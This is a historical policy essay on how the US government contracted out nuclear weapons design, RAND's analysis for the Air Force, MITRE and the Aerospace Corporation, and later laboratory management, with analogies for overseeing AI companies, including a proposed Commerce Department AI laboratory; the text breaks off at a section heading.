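Laboratory scientists gained the most influence over which weapons the government pursued. They proposed the hydrogen bomb and the X-ray laser before the government had asked for either. They also promoted the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. In 1973 Agnew told the Joint Committee that a small Los Alamos group was working aggressively to interest the Defense Department in weapons of this kind. Presidents and Congress still had to approve and pay for each project.

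The laboratories still chose the technical route, and officials could now consult a rival design team. Unlike the wartime scientists, laboratory directors also had influence over when the work would stop. Carter shortened his proposed test ban after hearing from the directors, and Shalikashvili would probably have opposed Clinton's if they had told him that tests were essential.

The president kept control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the laboratories helped strengthen that control. Agnew urged President Kennedy to install electronic locks on nuclear warheads so that anyone who seized them could not set them off. The armed services resisted because they wanted full control of their weapons, but Kennedy agreed to the locks.

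The government hardly changed its choice of operator. When Teller and the Air Force forced the commission to create a second laboratory, the commission gave it to the University of California, which already ran the first. In 1978 a university review recommended a board of overseers to supervise the laboratories more closely. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who campaigned against the weapons work, argued that the university's nominal control mainly shielded the laboratories from supervision by anyone else.

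## RAND and the Air Force

The weapons laboratories advised the government on bombs and had an interest in designing more of them. The RAND Corporation, in Santa Monica, California, mainly produced studies. The Air Force paid for most of its work in the 1950s but let its researchers choose many of their own questions. In one famous case, they used that freedom to change what the Air Force was trying to achieve with its bombers. RAND's relations with the Air Force worsened in the 1960s, after several of its researchers went to work for the secretary of defense.

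### From Douglas Aircraft to a non-profit corporation

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working for the service in peacetime. In October 1945 he met Edward Bowles, a wartime adviser from MIT, and several people from Douglas Aircraft, including its president, Donald Douglas, and the engineer Frank Collbohm. Collbohm later told a House subcommittee that no government procurement agency was then suitable for "buying brains rather than bolts and nuts".

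Arnold gave Douglas a contract late that year without taking bids or asking Congress, according to Friedman (1963), in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, a critical report in The Atlantic. Project RAND, short for "research and development", became a separate division of the company under Collbohm. General Curtis LeMay gave it its first task, a study of space satellites due within three weeks because the Navy had commissioned its own. RAND's anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), records that the report arrived two days before the Navy's. It correctly concluded that existing technology could put a satellite into orbit. The report also helped the Air Force compete with the Navy, and RAND's later work was often both technically sound and useful to the Air Force against rival services.

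The arrangement with Douglas created a conflict of interest. RAND's staff would see the Air Force's plans and recommend weapons, and Douglas might then bid to build them. To reassure the other aircraft companies, Collbohm set up an advisory council that included executives from Boeing, North American and Northrop as well as Donald Douglas. The council let Douglas's competitors see RAND's work, but it also meant that companies that sold aircraft to the Air Force supervised the people who advised it on what to buy.

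By 1948, Douglas's managers also thought RAND's privileged position was hurting their efforts to sell aircraft to the Air Force, according to Hounshell (1997) in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. RAND's researchers were uncomfortable in a company organised around products. The Air Force's chief of staff approved a separation in February 1948, RAND became a non-profit corporation on 14 May, and the contract moved to it on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*.

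The new corporation needed money of its own. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who became RAND's first chairman, was in a good position to raise it because he was helping to plan the Ford Foundation. The foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together provided $1 million, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. (Friedman describes a promised loan of $500,000 that later became a $1 million grant.) RAND could then put up its own building. The trustees still included business executives, but the corporation had no shareholders and did not sell aircraft.

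Other agencies copied the model. The political scientist Bruce Smith gave two reasons in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations* (1967). Civil-service rules made recruiting difficult, and the government feared conflicts of interest if it hired commercial companies to evaluate weapons and plan strategy. A non-profit body avoided both problems.

### A contract with room to choose

The contract called for "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force independent and objective analysis. RAND's anniversary volume describes three founding principles. The project would cover nearly everything the Air Force cared about, especially in the long term. Its analysts would have ready access to decision-makers but remain free of the service's doctrine. RAND would, as far as possible, choose the subjects and direction of its research. At Argonne, by contrast,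 department officials now authorise the work task by task.

RAND's freedom had limits. A group of Air Force officers formally approved its programme, and the regulation governing the project called for independent advice that would also help the Air Force carry out its plans. Friedman traced RAND's later quarrels with the Air Force to this contradiction, because an analyst who concluded that a plan was wrong could not both say so and help carry it out.

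RAND's income grew from about $3.5 million in 1948 to about $20 million in 1962, and its staff grew from about 255 to nearly 1,100. According to Friedman, all of the income in the early years came from the Air Force, though Hounshell notes that the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists.

RAND was also free to fail. Its first large "systems analysis", a comparison of whole combinations of equipment and tactics, looked for the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson's team ran calculations for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find the most damage per dollar, and recommended large numbers of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft. Air Force pilots, who wanted faster and more advanced bombers, hated the result. The team had also ignored how little fissile material the country had for bombs. After a second disappointing study, of air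 defence, RAND gave up looking for a general theory of air warfare and concentrated on narrower problems, such as where to put bombers.

### The overseas bases study

In 1951 the Air Force was planning new overseas bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union. Its main bomber, the B-47, could reach targets about 1,750 nautical miles away and return. Bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industrial areas. SAC therefore planned to keep about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions, mostly in the United States in peacetime and fly them to about 70 overseas bases when a war began.

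The Air Staff, the service's headquarters, asked RAND to help choose locations for bomber bases. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in the anniversary volume, says planners expected a list of bases that would make the bombers most effective. They assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. The logician Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues instead asked how much of the force would survive a Soviet first strike, and whether what remained could strike back.

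*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), RAND report R-266, examined the distances from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet airspace, to its source of supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. Moving closer to the targets saved fuel and tankers but made the base easier to hit. The team calculated the combined effect of these distances on cost, on losses to Soviet fighters and on losses on the ground. They compared several base systems for 1956 to 1961, assuming a war in which the enemy attacked SAC while it was carrying out its mission.

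Under the original plan, most of the bombers would suffer serious damage on the ground. Extra defences would help, but bombers at overseas bases would remain more vulnerable than those operating from the United States, and the gap would widen as the Soviet Union built more and better weapons. Keeping the bombers at home and refuelling them entirely in the air would make them safer, but it would need so many expensive tankers that total striking power would fall drastically. It would also send the bombers in on short northern routes, where Soviet fighters could more easily concentrate against them.

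The team preferred to base the bombers in the United States and have them land at overseas bases only to refuel. An attack on one of those bases would catch few bombers because each would be there only briefly. The bombers at home would also need better radar warning and faster evacuation.

The Air Force had a serious argument for operating overseas. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) calculated that a force overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. They acknowledged that the Air Force gave this advantage great weight, but argued that its importance depended on how a campaign developed. It would be worth little if Soviet bombs destroyed the aircraft before their second mission.

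R-266 broke less with official plans than its reputation suggests. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves wrote that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred, that it had adopted refuelling bases for some of its B-47s, and that most of the locations it had chosen would still be useful. The larger change was that planners, who had judged bases by how well they supported an attack, now also had to consider what would remain after an enemy attack.

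### How RAND sold the idea

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, had the work sped up in 1952. Officers on the Air Staff and at SAC helped the analysts, who also visited SAC's bases to learn how it operated. A second RAND team independently checked part of the findings. In 1953 the analysts issued a short report and briefed the Air Staff and several commands, well before the full study came out in April 1954.

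An Air Staff committee wrote its own assessment of the work in September 1953. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) lists that assessment among several studies that found a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. The analysts therefore had support from the Air Force's own staff, but Builder recalls that many officers disliked their solution and that pressing it so aggressively did not endear the analysts to their opponents.

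In the 1956 follow-up, Wohlstetter's group extended the argument to bombers based in the United States and to the long-range missiles the Soviet Union was expected to have by 1960 or 1961. They criticised war games in which American bombers always retaliated, because the games usually assumed adequate warning and did not let the enemy try to avoid radar. They also argued that a large but unprotected force would invite an attack, since the Soviet Union could win only by striking first. A bigger force would still be vulnerable, because one bomb could destroy many aircraft on the ground.

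RAND recommended about fifty measures, including more radar to the south, alternative airfields and shelters for aircraft. They would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and the urgent decisions required less than $60 million. RAND also said its study had no bearing on how many B-52 bombers the country needed, so the Air Force could accept the advice without giving up any aircraft.

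Some officers continued to resist. In 1960, in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter was still reassuring an Air Force general that he considered the bases indispensable for other purposes. But when the Air Force developed the Atlas around 1960, RAND's Henry Rowen, who had co-written R-266, argued for moving the missile's launchers from above ground to protected silos, and the Air Force agreed.

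This is the clearest case of a contractor changing its sponsor's goal, although RAND's analysts could reasonably reply that they were holding the Air Force to a goal the country already had. They cited a presidential commission's report from January 1948 as evidence that American policy had aimed for years at a force able to retaliate after an attack. Either way, they persuaded the Air Force to take seriously a question it had not asked. The case was also unusual. Hounshell complains that histories of RAND, including Smith's 1966 book, *The RAND Corporation*, interpret the organization largely through the bases study, and he compares this to describing an elephant from its tail.

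### RAND's researchers go to the Pentagon

RAND gained a second powerful customer in 1961, when Robert McNamara became President Kennedy's secretary of defense. McNamara had closely read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by RAND's Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, and he hired Hitch as the Pentagon's comptroller. Rowen and the economist Alain Enthoven also joined the Pentagon. They brought budgeting methods that RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. Officials now compared weapons by what each would achieve for its cost, regardless of which service wanted it.

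These comparisons went badly for the Air Force. McNamara cancelled Skybolt, a missile that bombers would launch in flight, and ended plans to produce the B-70 bomber. A former official wrote in American Heritage that opposition to the B-70 rested mainly on RAND's studies, which had shown how easily missiles could destroy bombers concentrated on a few bases. The Air Force had paid for those studies, and McNamara's staff used them to deny it the bomber. An agency that hired an AI company could likewise have work it funded used against it if the company's former staff took charge of the department above it.

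The Air Force's first attempt to tighten its control of RAND failed. Air Force secretary Eugene Zuckert made the attempt in 1962, when Congress was pressing for cuts in spending on defence consultants. Collbohm replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it immediately. After hearing him out, Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, reported that, "with a gun at our head", he had agreed to keep the old terms. Like DuPont in 1942, RAND could credibly threaten to stop work, and the Air Force had come to depend on it heavily.

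Pressure on RAND's managers worked better. Friedman reported in 1963 that the Air Force threatened to cut RAND's funds when the contract came up for renewal. Some staff wanted to look for other clients, but the managers promised to curb some of the researchers who were most critical of the Air Force. Vice-president Larry Henderson sympathised with the complaint that researchers were "end running" to the secretary of defense, and said RAND watched how much consulting they did there. Some researchers resigned. RAND's independence from the Air Force therefore didn't fully protect its researchers from their own managers.

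Over the next few years RAND and the Air Force drifted apart. The Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for more RAND research that contradicted the Air Force, and the Air Force built up its own analysts. In 1966 RAND decided to widen its work into social policy. Collbohm, who had run RAND from the beginning, also left, and Rowen succeeded him. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, in a hostile account published by the American Empire Project, says the Pentagon disputes forced Collbohm out in 1966, although RAND lists him as president until 1967.

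### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 McNamara engaged a group of analysts to study why the United States had not succeeded in Vietnam. One was Daniel Ellsberg, an economic theorist who had worked at RAND on and off since 1958. Rowen had brought him back there. Ellsberg had turned against the war, and in 1969 he smuggled a copy of the classified study out of RAND. He left RAND in 1970 and gave the study to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. RAND (2023) gives the same sequence in its statement on his death.

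The Defense Department announced that it was cancelling RAND's security clearance. Newton Minow, who had been RAND's chairman for only a few weeks, thought this could have shut the organisation down. In *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand when the Pentagon Papers came out*, he describes going straight to Washington to see David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense. RAND survived, and the Air Force kept its contract, renaming it Project Air Force in 1976. But Rowen announced his resignation in November 1971. Some board members and military clients had already disliked his emphasis on social policy.

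The government didn't own RAND's building or employ its staff, so it could not install a new operator as it had at Hanford. But it had power over RAND because it controlled access to secrets. Without a clearance, RAND would have lost most of its defence work almost immediately.

### Better advice or intellectual cover?

RAND's defenders argue that the Air Force got better advice because it could not dictate the answers. The bases study supports them, as does RAND's work in the 1970s urging pilotless aircraft on a service run by pilots. RAND also told the Air Force that NASA's estimates of the Space Shuttle's cost and capability were drastically wrong, and warned it not to rely too heavily on the shuttle. Most of these examples come from RAND's anniversary volume, which favours its successes. But the volume also records that new ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and nervous managers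 before they reached the Air Force. In the late 1950s, officers on the Air Staff delayed the release of a RAND study of limited nuclear war because it contradicted their assumptions.

Critics answer that the Air Force was buying respectability. An Air Force spokesman told Friedman that one of RAND's less direct accomplishments was to give "prestige type support for favored Air Force proposals" to the Defense Department and Congress. RAND's missile research also helped the Air Force take the lead over the Army and Navy in long-range missiles. Collbohm testified that whatever RAND took on should "mesh in" with a programme that was mainly the Air Force's. In *Soldiers of Reason*, Alex Abella called RAND's analysts "the advocates, planners, and courtiers of an ever-expanding America" (quoted in Schwarz's 2008 review, *America's Think Tank*).

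Friedman thought that RAND was often objective about weapons but rarely departed from the Air Force's view of the Cold War. For example, when it analysed proposals for a nuclear test ban, it always looked for their flaws. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, RAND predicted that a crash Soviet missile programme would put the Soviets ahead by 1961. The prediction was wrong, but it encouraged the United States to build missiles faster. Hounshell adds that RAND's research and several of its researchers helped Kennedy's campaign promote the "missile gap", which did not exist.

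The record fits both descriptions because they concern different questions. RAND's analysts thought independently about how to deter the Soviet Union, and on that subject they told the Air Force things it did not want to hear. But they mostly shared its belief that deterrence required a large and constantly improving nuclear force, so their work under the contract did little to test that belief. A sponsor that wanted its basic assumptions challenged would have needed advisers who disagreed with it from the start.

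### The five decisions at RAND

RAND produced advice and not weapons, so its influence over each decision depended on whether officials listened.

The Air Force set the broad goal of preparing for air warfare, but RAND chose many of the specific questions. The bases study showed that RAND's choice of question could change the goal, though officials still had to adopt the new goal and did so slowly.

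RAND had almost complete control over how it did its research, and its studies influenced the designs of satellites and missiles. In the 1950s, several senior officials and Air Force officers suggested that RAND also take charge of systems engineering for the long-range missile, which meant making all the missile's parts work together. But Collbohm refused because he thought this would change RAND unacceptably, and another company took the job.

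The Air Force could set a deadline, as LeMay did for the satellite study, or threaten to reduce RAND's budget. RAND's power over the pace of its work and when to stop came from its ability to close, a threat Collbohm used successfully in 1962. It had no control over when the government would stop building the weapons it studied.

The Air Force could ignore a report or delay its release, but it had trouble keeping RAND's ideas to itself. Researchers published much of their work and took their methods to McNamara's Pentagon. DuPont could hand over all the plutonium it made, but a RAND analyst who delivered a study still knew what was in it. Ellsberg's illegal photocopying was a much more dramatic loss of control. The weights of an AI model can also be copied, so holding the original would not give a government sole control of the model.

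Arnold chose Douglas as the operator without a competition. With the Air Force's approval, RAND then replaced Douglas, keeping the same leader and much the same work. The Air Force never found another contractor to take over the project. When it became dissatisfied in the 1960s, it developed its own analysts while continuing to pay RAND.

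## MITRE, the Aerospace Corporation and the rule against advising while selling

After RAND refused to manage the engineering of the Air Force's long-range missile, the job went to Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company whose financial backer made aircraft parts. The Air Force did not have enough experts of its own to write the missile's specifications, compare manufacturers' proposals and check their work. Governments often have this problem with a new technology, because the people who understand it best tend to work for companies that hope to supply it. An official ordering an advanced AI system would also struggle to find an expert adviser with no stake in the sale.

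Between 1948 and 1960 the Air Force settled on private non-profit organisations that could advise on equipment but not sell it. RAND's move out of Douglas Aircraft was an early step. MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation were more involved than RAND because their engineers supervised the construction of whole weapon systems.

### How SAGE led to MITRE

RAND studied air defence in the late 1940s, but the Air Force decided that the research RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its schedule. The three armed services therefore asked MIT to set up a laboratory, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Lincoln Laboratory opened in 1951, and MIT took no fee for running it.

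Lincoln's engineers developed SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radar stations sent their readings to digital computers, which tracked aircraft and helped controllers direct weapons against them. SAGE was one of the first systems to use a digital computer to control events as they happened.

By 1958 the Air Force needed someone to put SAGE into operation, which meant making its radars, communications, computers and control centres work together and with a new generation of interceptor weapons. The Air Force lacked the staff for this systems engineering and did not want to hire a profit-making company, which might favour its own equipment. MIT thought the task had little to do with Lincoln's scientific mission. So Lincoln's Computer Systems Division became the core of a new non-profit corporation, MITRE, which did the systems engineering and made no hardware.

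The Air Force applied the same reasoning to SAGE's training and computer programs. The RAND division that handled them had grown to twice the size of the rest of RAND, and in December 1957 it became the independent System Development Corporation. The corporation was originally planned as a profit-making company, but the Air Force rejected that plan because of possible conflicts of interest.

MITRE's engineers had no equipment to sell, but they came from the laboratory that had developed SAGE. That background prepared them to make the system work but left them poorly placed to advise the Air Force against building it.

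### Ramo-Wooldridge and the missile programme

In February 1954 a committee of advisers told the Air Force that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. The Air Force put the technical and buying decisions in one office and hired Ramo-Wooldridge as its systems engineer. The company quickly recruited scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research laboratories. These recruits could see the government's plans and the confidential data of the manufacturers they supervised.

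The first Atlas missile flew in June 1957, and by the end of the year the Air Force had successfully launched both Atlas and the shorter-range Thor. The Office of Technology Assessment considers this well ahead of the committee's forecast, although a successful test flight does not make a missile ready for use.

A clause in Ramo-Wooldridge's contract barred it from making missile hardware, but the clause did not apply to Thompson Products, which had financed the company and supplied parts to aircraft makers. After the two merged in 1958 to form the company later known as TRW, the missile engineers worked for a wholly owned subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories. An engineer there could read a competitor's design and, in principle, help the parent company bid against it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes this as a potential conflict of interest and cites no contract that was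 steered to Thompson. But competitors had to hand over their data without knowing whether the safeguards worked.

Committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories into a non-profit body like RAND. Congress had trouble finding out how well the missile programme was being managed, and in a December 1960 review GAO complained that the Air Force had withheld records that the auditors considered essential. The Air Force called the records "privileged" and did not claim that releasing them would endanger military security.

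### Replacing an adviser that the government did not own

The company did not want to give up Space Technology Laboratories. Unlike the plant at Hanford, the subsidiary and its buildings did not belong to the government, so the Air Force asked a committee of private citizens to organise a replacement. The Aerospace Corporation was founded in California on 3 June 1960. A week later the Air Force advanced it $5 million, so it did not have to raise money from a foundation, as RAND had.

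Aerospace grew from 15 employees at the end of its first month to more than 1,700 after six months, and three-quarters of them came from Space Technology Laboratories. Aerospace also bought its first buildings from that company and paid it to continue some of the work during the transition. For many of the engineers, then, the main change was that their new employer had no parent company selling parts. A government that wanted independent advice from an AI company's safety researchers might have to recruit them in much the same way, and the company could try to keep them.

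Aerospace planned future systems, drew up initial designs, evaluated manufacturers' proposals and oversaw the development of hardware. The Air Force wrote clauses into the manufacturers' contracts that gave Aerospace access to their facilities, staff and information. It also insisted that if Aerospace closed, any assets left after paying its debts would go to the government, which gave the Air Force some of an owner's protection even though Aerospace was a private corporation. RAND's charter, by contrast, left the distribution of its assets to the Ford Foundation.

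The same problem arose outside missile work. In 1957 the Air Force gave a planning office to Melpar, a company that sold test equipment to the Defense Department. Other companies objected, and so did part of the Air Force. The next year RAND helped to set up a non-profit replacement, Analytic Services, with staff from Melpar's office.

### What the rules require

The government wrote common rules for these centres only much later. It adopted the name FFRDC in 1967, issued a common policy in 1984 and revised the purchasing regulations to match in 1990. The rules, which depend on one another, codified much of what the Air Force had worked out with RAND, MITRE and Aerospace.

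Companies are more willing to share their data with an adviser that cannot bid against them. But a centre that cannot look for ordinary customers needs a reliable source of work, so its sponsor promises reasonable continuity of support. The five-year reviews exist partly because that promise could keep a centre open after it is no longer needed.

Congress also limits how much the Defense Department can spend at its centres. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the government ordinarily sets a minimum quality and takes the lowest price, but with an FFRDC it looks for the best quality, so it needs a limit on total spending instead. Congress capped spending at Aerospace in 1961 and at the centres generally in 1964, although it did not enforce the general cap until 1967. By 1995 the cap was below the demand for the centres' work.

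### The Bell Report

In July 1961, President Kennedy asked for a review of the government's research contracts. The result was the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. The other signatories included Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and James Webb, the head of NASA.

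Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and outside institutions did over 80 percent of the work. Bell and his colleagues wanted this partnership to continue. They considered it widely accepted that a firm advising the government on a system should not then seek a contract to develop or supply a major part of it. But they thought that even with honest advisers, full-time officials had to decide what work to do, who would do it, when and at what cost, and had to be able to supervise the work and evaluate the results.

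The government therefore needed enough technical competence to keep outside advice from becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking". An official who cannot tell whether a recommendation is sound can only approve or reject it blindly. Bell's group thought that some agencies, particularly the Defense Department, had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do the work of senior officials, though it believed they were correcting this. It also warned that a series of individually sensible contracts could gradually erode the government's ability to manage research.

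Pay made the problem worse, because officials in charge of major programmes often earned much less than the contractors' employees who worked on parts of them. Contractors could therefore hire away the people the government needed to supervise them. The group recommended higher federal salaries, more challenging work for government laboratories and more authority for their directors. In his letter sending the report to Congress, Kennedy (1962) urged lawmakers to reform federal pay that session.

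The group also saw that non-profit status did not remove every conflict of interest, because a non-profit's managers still want it to survive and grow. An adviser like Aerospace could not profit from selling missile parts, but it could benefit from a missile programme that needed a lot of supervision.

Officials who lacked good ways to judge technical work tended to check whether contractors had followed administrative and financial procedures. In 1964 and 1965, for example, a House subcommittee examined Aerospace's salaries, buildings, moving costs and sick leave, but did not try to evaluate its technical performance. Congress then required Aerospace to get congressional authorisation before buying property. When the corporation needed a new building in the 1970s, approval took two years.

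### Complaints about cost, growth and dependence

The earliest complaints were about money. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called the use of non-profit contractors largely "a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". It thought Aerospace's salaries and overheads were too high and cut the corporation's funding. Companies objected that the centres were subsidised, untaxed competitors that poached their engineers.

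The committee was right that the centres avoided federal pay limits, which was one reason they existed. A witness told the committee that the government could not have set up Aerospace within the civil service in the time available. Whether the results justified the cost is harder to judge. By the mid-1990s Aerospace was citing 71 consecutive launches in seven years without a major failure, all on vehicles whose development it had overseen, while about one in six commercial launches failed. These were Aerospace's own figures, and the military may also have paid for more testing than commercial customers did. GAO found that Aerospace and MITRE received about 57 percent of the funding for the Defense Department's centres in fiscal 1995, and that a member of technical staff at those centres cost about $181,000 on average. Neither figure shows what the same work would have cost elsewhere.

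Critics also complained that the centres kept taking on new work. MITRE began with SAGE, added air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1959, and was working for NASA by 1966 and for Britain by 1973. By 1975 its professional staff spent 37 percent of their hours on non-defence work. Some of this made technical sense, because air traffic control and air defence used many of the same technologies. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had also encouraged it in 1969, when he asked the centres to apply their skills to civilian problems. The spending ceilings did not keep up with inflation, so the centres had to cut staff or find other customers, and those that found them were accused of poaching. In 1976 the Pentagon reversed course and told Aerospace and MITRE's Massachusetts office to do only defence work.

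MITRE kept growing anyway, and by the mid-1990s it had revenues of almost $600 million, two of its present six FFRDCs and more than 50 other clients. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (August 1996) reported that overly broad mission statements might let centres drift beyond their proper scope or do work that only officials should do. GAO also found the Defense Department's controls on objectivity "sparse and inadequate", because the department required little more than an approved conflict-of-interest policy. The first problem is hard to avoid because the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows centres to do work "integral to the mission and operation" of the sponsor.

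Defenders point out that the government has closed or released many centres, with the Defense Department's total falling from 43 in 1961 to six in 1978. But most of those that lost the label carried on without it, and some became ordinary companies. A Defense Science Board task force strongly endorsed the remaining centres in 1976, and the Pentagon concluded that it still needed them even though many more private companies could now do some of the work. The Office of Technology Assessment was also broadly sympathetic, but the panel that advised it included people from MITRE, RAND and Lincoln Laboratory.

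Dependence on one sponsor threatened honest advice. Johns Hopkins University ran the Army's equivalent of RAND, the Operations Research Office. When the Army wanted to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson, the university refused. In 1961 the Army and the university agreed to end the contract, and the Army moved the staff and their work to a new body, the Research Analysis Corporation. One senior employee joked that its initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". The Army later withdrew its support from the corporation too, and a private company bought it.

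Having several clients would reduce this pressure, but it would also encourage the growth that GAO criticised. The Bell group tentatively concluded that RAND should be free to work for many clients, since its main value was its detachment. It thought Aerospace was for the time being more useful as the agent of a single client, because it directed manufacturers on the Air Force's behalf. The Air Force therefore got a loyal supervisor for its missile programme but had to look elsewhere for advice on whether it needed the missile.

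### Who decided what in the missile programme

The Air Force chose the goal of an intercontinental missile on the advice of outside scientists. Ramo-Wooldridge and later Aerospace had the most influence over the technical approach, because they prepared designs and judged the manufacturers' proposals. Air Force officers made the formal decisions but relied on these engineers to explain the choices. The engineers could advise on the schedule but had no authority to stop the programme and no say over how the missiles were used.

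Congress had unusual influence over the choice of operator. Its investigations led the Air Force to replace a contractor that was apparently doing the job well, because the contractor's parent company might gain from the role. Competitors' complaints helped bring this about, and they were possible because several companies could build missile parts. If only two or three companies could build a particular AI system, there would be fewer competitors to object to a conflict of interest, and each might hope to become the adviser.

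### A proposed AI laboratory at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a similar centre for AI, a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. Unlike the Defense Department, Commerce faces no standing ban on creating FFRDCs. Its only existing one is a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs.

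The laboratory would develop ways to measure what AI models can do and how reliably they do it, and help write international standards. It would also look for security problems, such as hidden backdoors or prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and advise on which models or chips might need export controls. Its staff would mostly study models that companies had already trained. They might build small models for experiments, but the federation says an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create. Testing existing models would take millions of dollars of computing a year.

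The federation suggests that a prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time given how fast AI changes.

The main argument for the laboratory is that, as an FFRDC, it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. The laboratory could also let researchers publish their work. The federation thinks the combination would attract people who want more freedom than companies allow, as universities already do despite much lower salaries.

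Since the laboratory would not sell AI models, it would avoid the conflict that Ramo-Wooldridge had. But it would have less power to inspect than Aerospace, which could examine manufacturers' work because the Air Force was buying the missiles and could write access into the contracts. Commerce is not the main customer for AI models, so the laboratory would depend more on companies' cooperation, at least for models they had not released.

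Two other conflicts would remain. The federation notes that top researchers may own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. Those shares would still be a conflict if the researchers tested the companies' products at an FFRDC. The laboratory would also serve a department that wants to promote American AI exports, and the federation presents better testing partly as a way to increase them. If the laboratory found a serious fault in a leading American model, it would be reporting that fault to a sponsor trying to promote the model's sale abroad.

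Before creating an FFRDC, an agency must show that the government has enough expertise to judge its work. The federation would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that already tests AI models, for that expertise. But the argument for the laboratory is that Commerce cannot easily hire and keep such experts. If the laboratory paid much better, some of the people best able to supervise it might leave to work there, as the Bell group saw happen with earlier contractors.

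## For-profit operators at Los Alamos and at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

In 1960 the Air Force had to set up a new corporation and hire away a company's engineers to replace one adviser on missiles. A government that owns the laboratory should find it easier to change the operator, since the buildings and most of the people stay where they are. The United States has changed the operator at Los Alamos twice, in 2006 and 2018. Britain put contractors in charge of its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes the country's nuclear warheads, in 1993 and took back control in 2021. In both countries companies earned a fee for running the site and later lost the work.

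### The Galvin report

For decades the University of California ran Los Alamos for a modest fixed payment and described the work as a public service. By the early 1990s the university's managers felt that the Department of Energy was taking over the running of the laboratory. In 1990 and 1991 the department sent 61 inspectors to the Berkeley laboratory, which the university also ran. Over five weeks they wrote 700 pages and found no serious violations of environmental or safety rules, according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), a history of the university's weapons work.

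A task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola reached a similar view of the whole system in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), usually called the Galvin report. After ten months of study, it concluded that the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory had become "a virtual GOGO" (government-owned, government-operated).

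Galvin's group collected about forty examples. Some major laboratories had to obey about 30,000 requirements in the department's orders. After an employee of one contractor had a car accident, everyone who drove on laboratory business had to take defensive driving lessons. A laboratory that wanted an outside supplier to run its 22-worker cafeteria had to write a complete workforce restructuring plan. Audit teams had as many as 150 members, and some audits took six months.

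Senior inspectors told Galvin's group that they checked a laboratory's procedures because they saw little "product" by which to judge whether it was worth its money. The Bell group had noticed the same habit in 1962. Department officials also told Galvin's group that many members of Congress wanted the department to oversee contractors' employees as if they worked for the government.

The group proposed moving the laboratories into one or more non-profit corporations, with trustees appointed by the president. The department would buy results from the corporations and leave the methods to them. Members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories, because of the strict controls on weapons design.

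The evidence for this remedy was weaker than the evidence for the complaint. The group estimated the savings by asking people who worked at the laboratories, whose answers ranged from 10 to 50 percent. Most of the examples also came from people who had been audited. Congress and the department kept the existing system, and officials promised to cut back their orders.

### A fee that officials could cut

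As it tightened supervision, the department also sought financial leverage over its operators. In 1991 it proposed paying them a larger fee, part of which they could lose. General McCormack had wanted the same leverage over AT&T at Sandia in 1949. The University of California's Regents heard that the proposed fee suited a defence contractor but not the university's traditional role.

The university nevertheless accepted a fee that depended on its performance in 1992. It drafted the performance standards itself, and the department agreed to them. The university hoped that officials would judge it on outcomes and stop issuing instructions about procedures. Pelfrey reports that the department often ignored every evaluation but its own. The university's office for supervising the laboratories grew from one manager and a secretary to more than twenty people.

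Galvin's group also found that businesslike contracts gave operators a stronger reason to profit from inventions made at the laboratories, and it expected this to obstruct other companies that wanted to use those inventions. An AI company running a government project would have the same motive and a much larger market for what it learned.

### The scandals of 1999 to 2003

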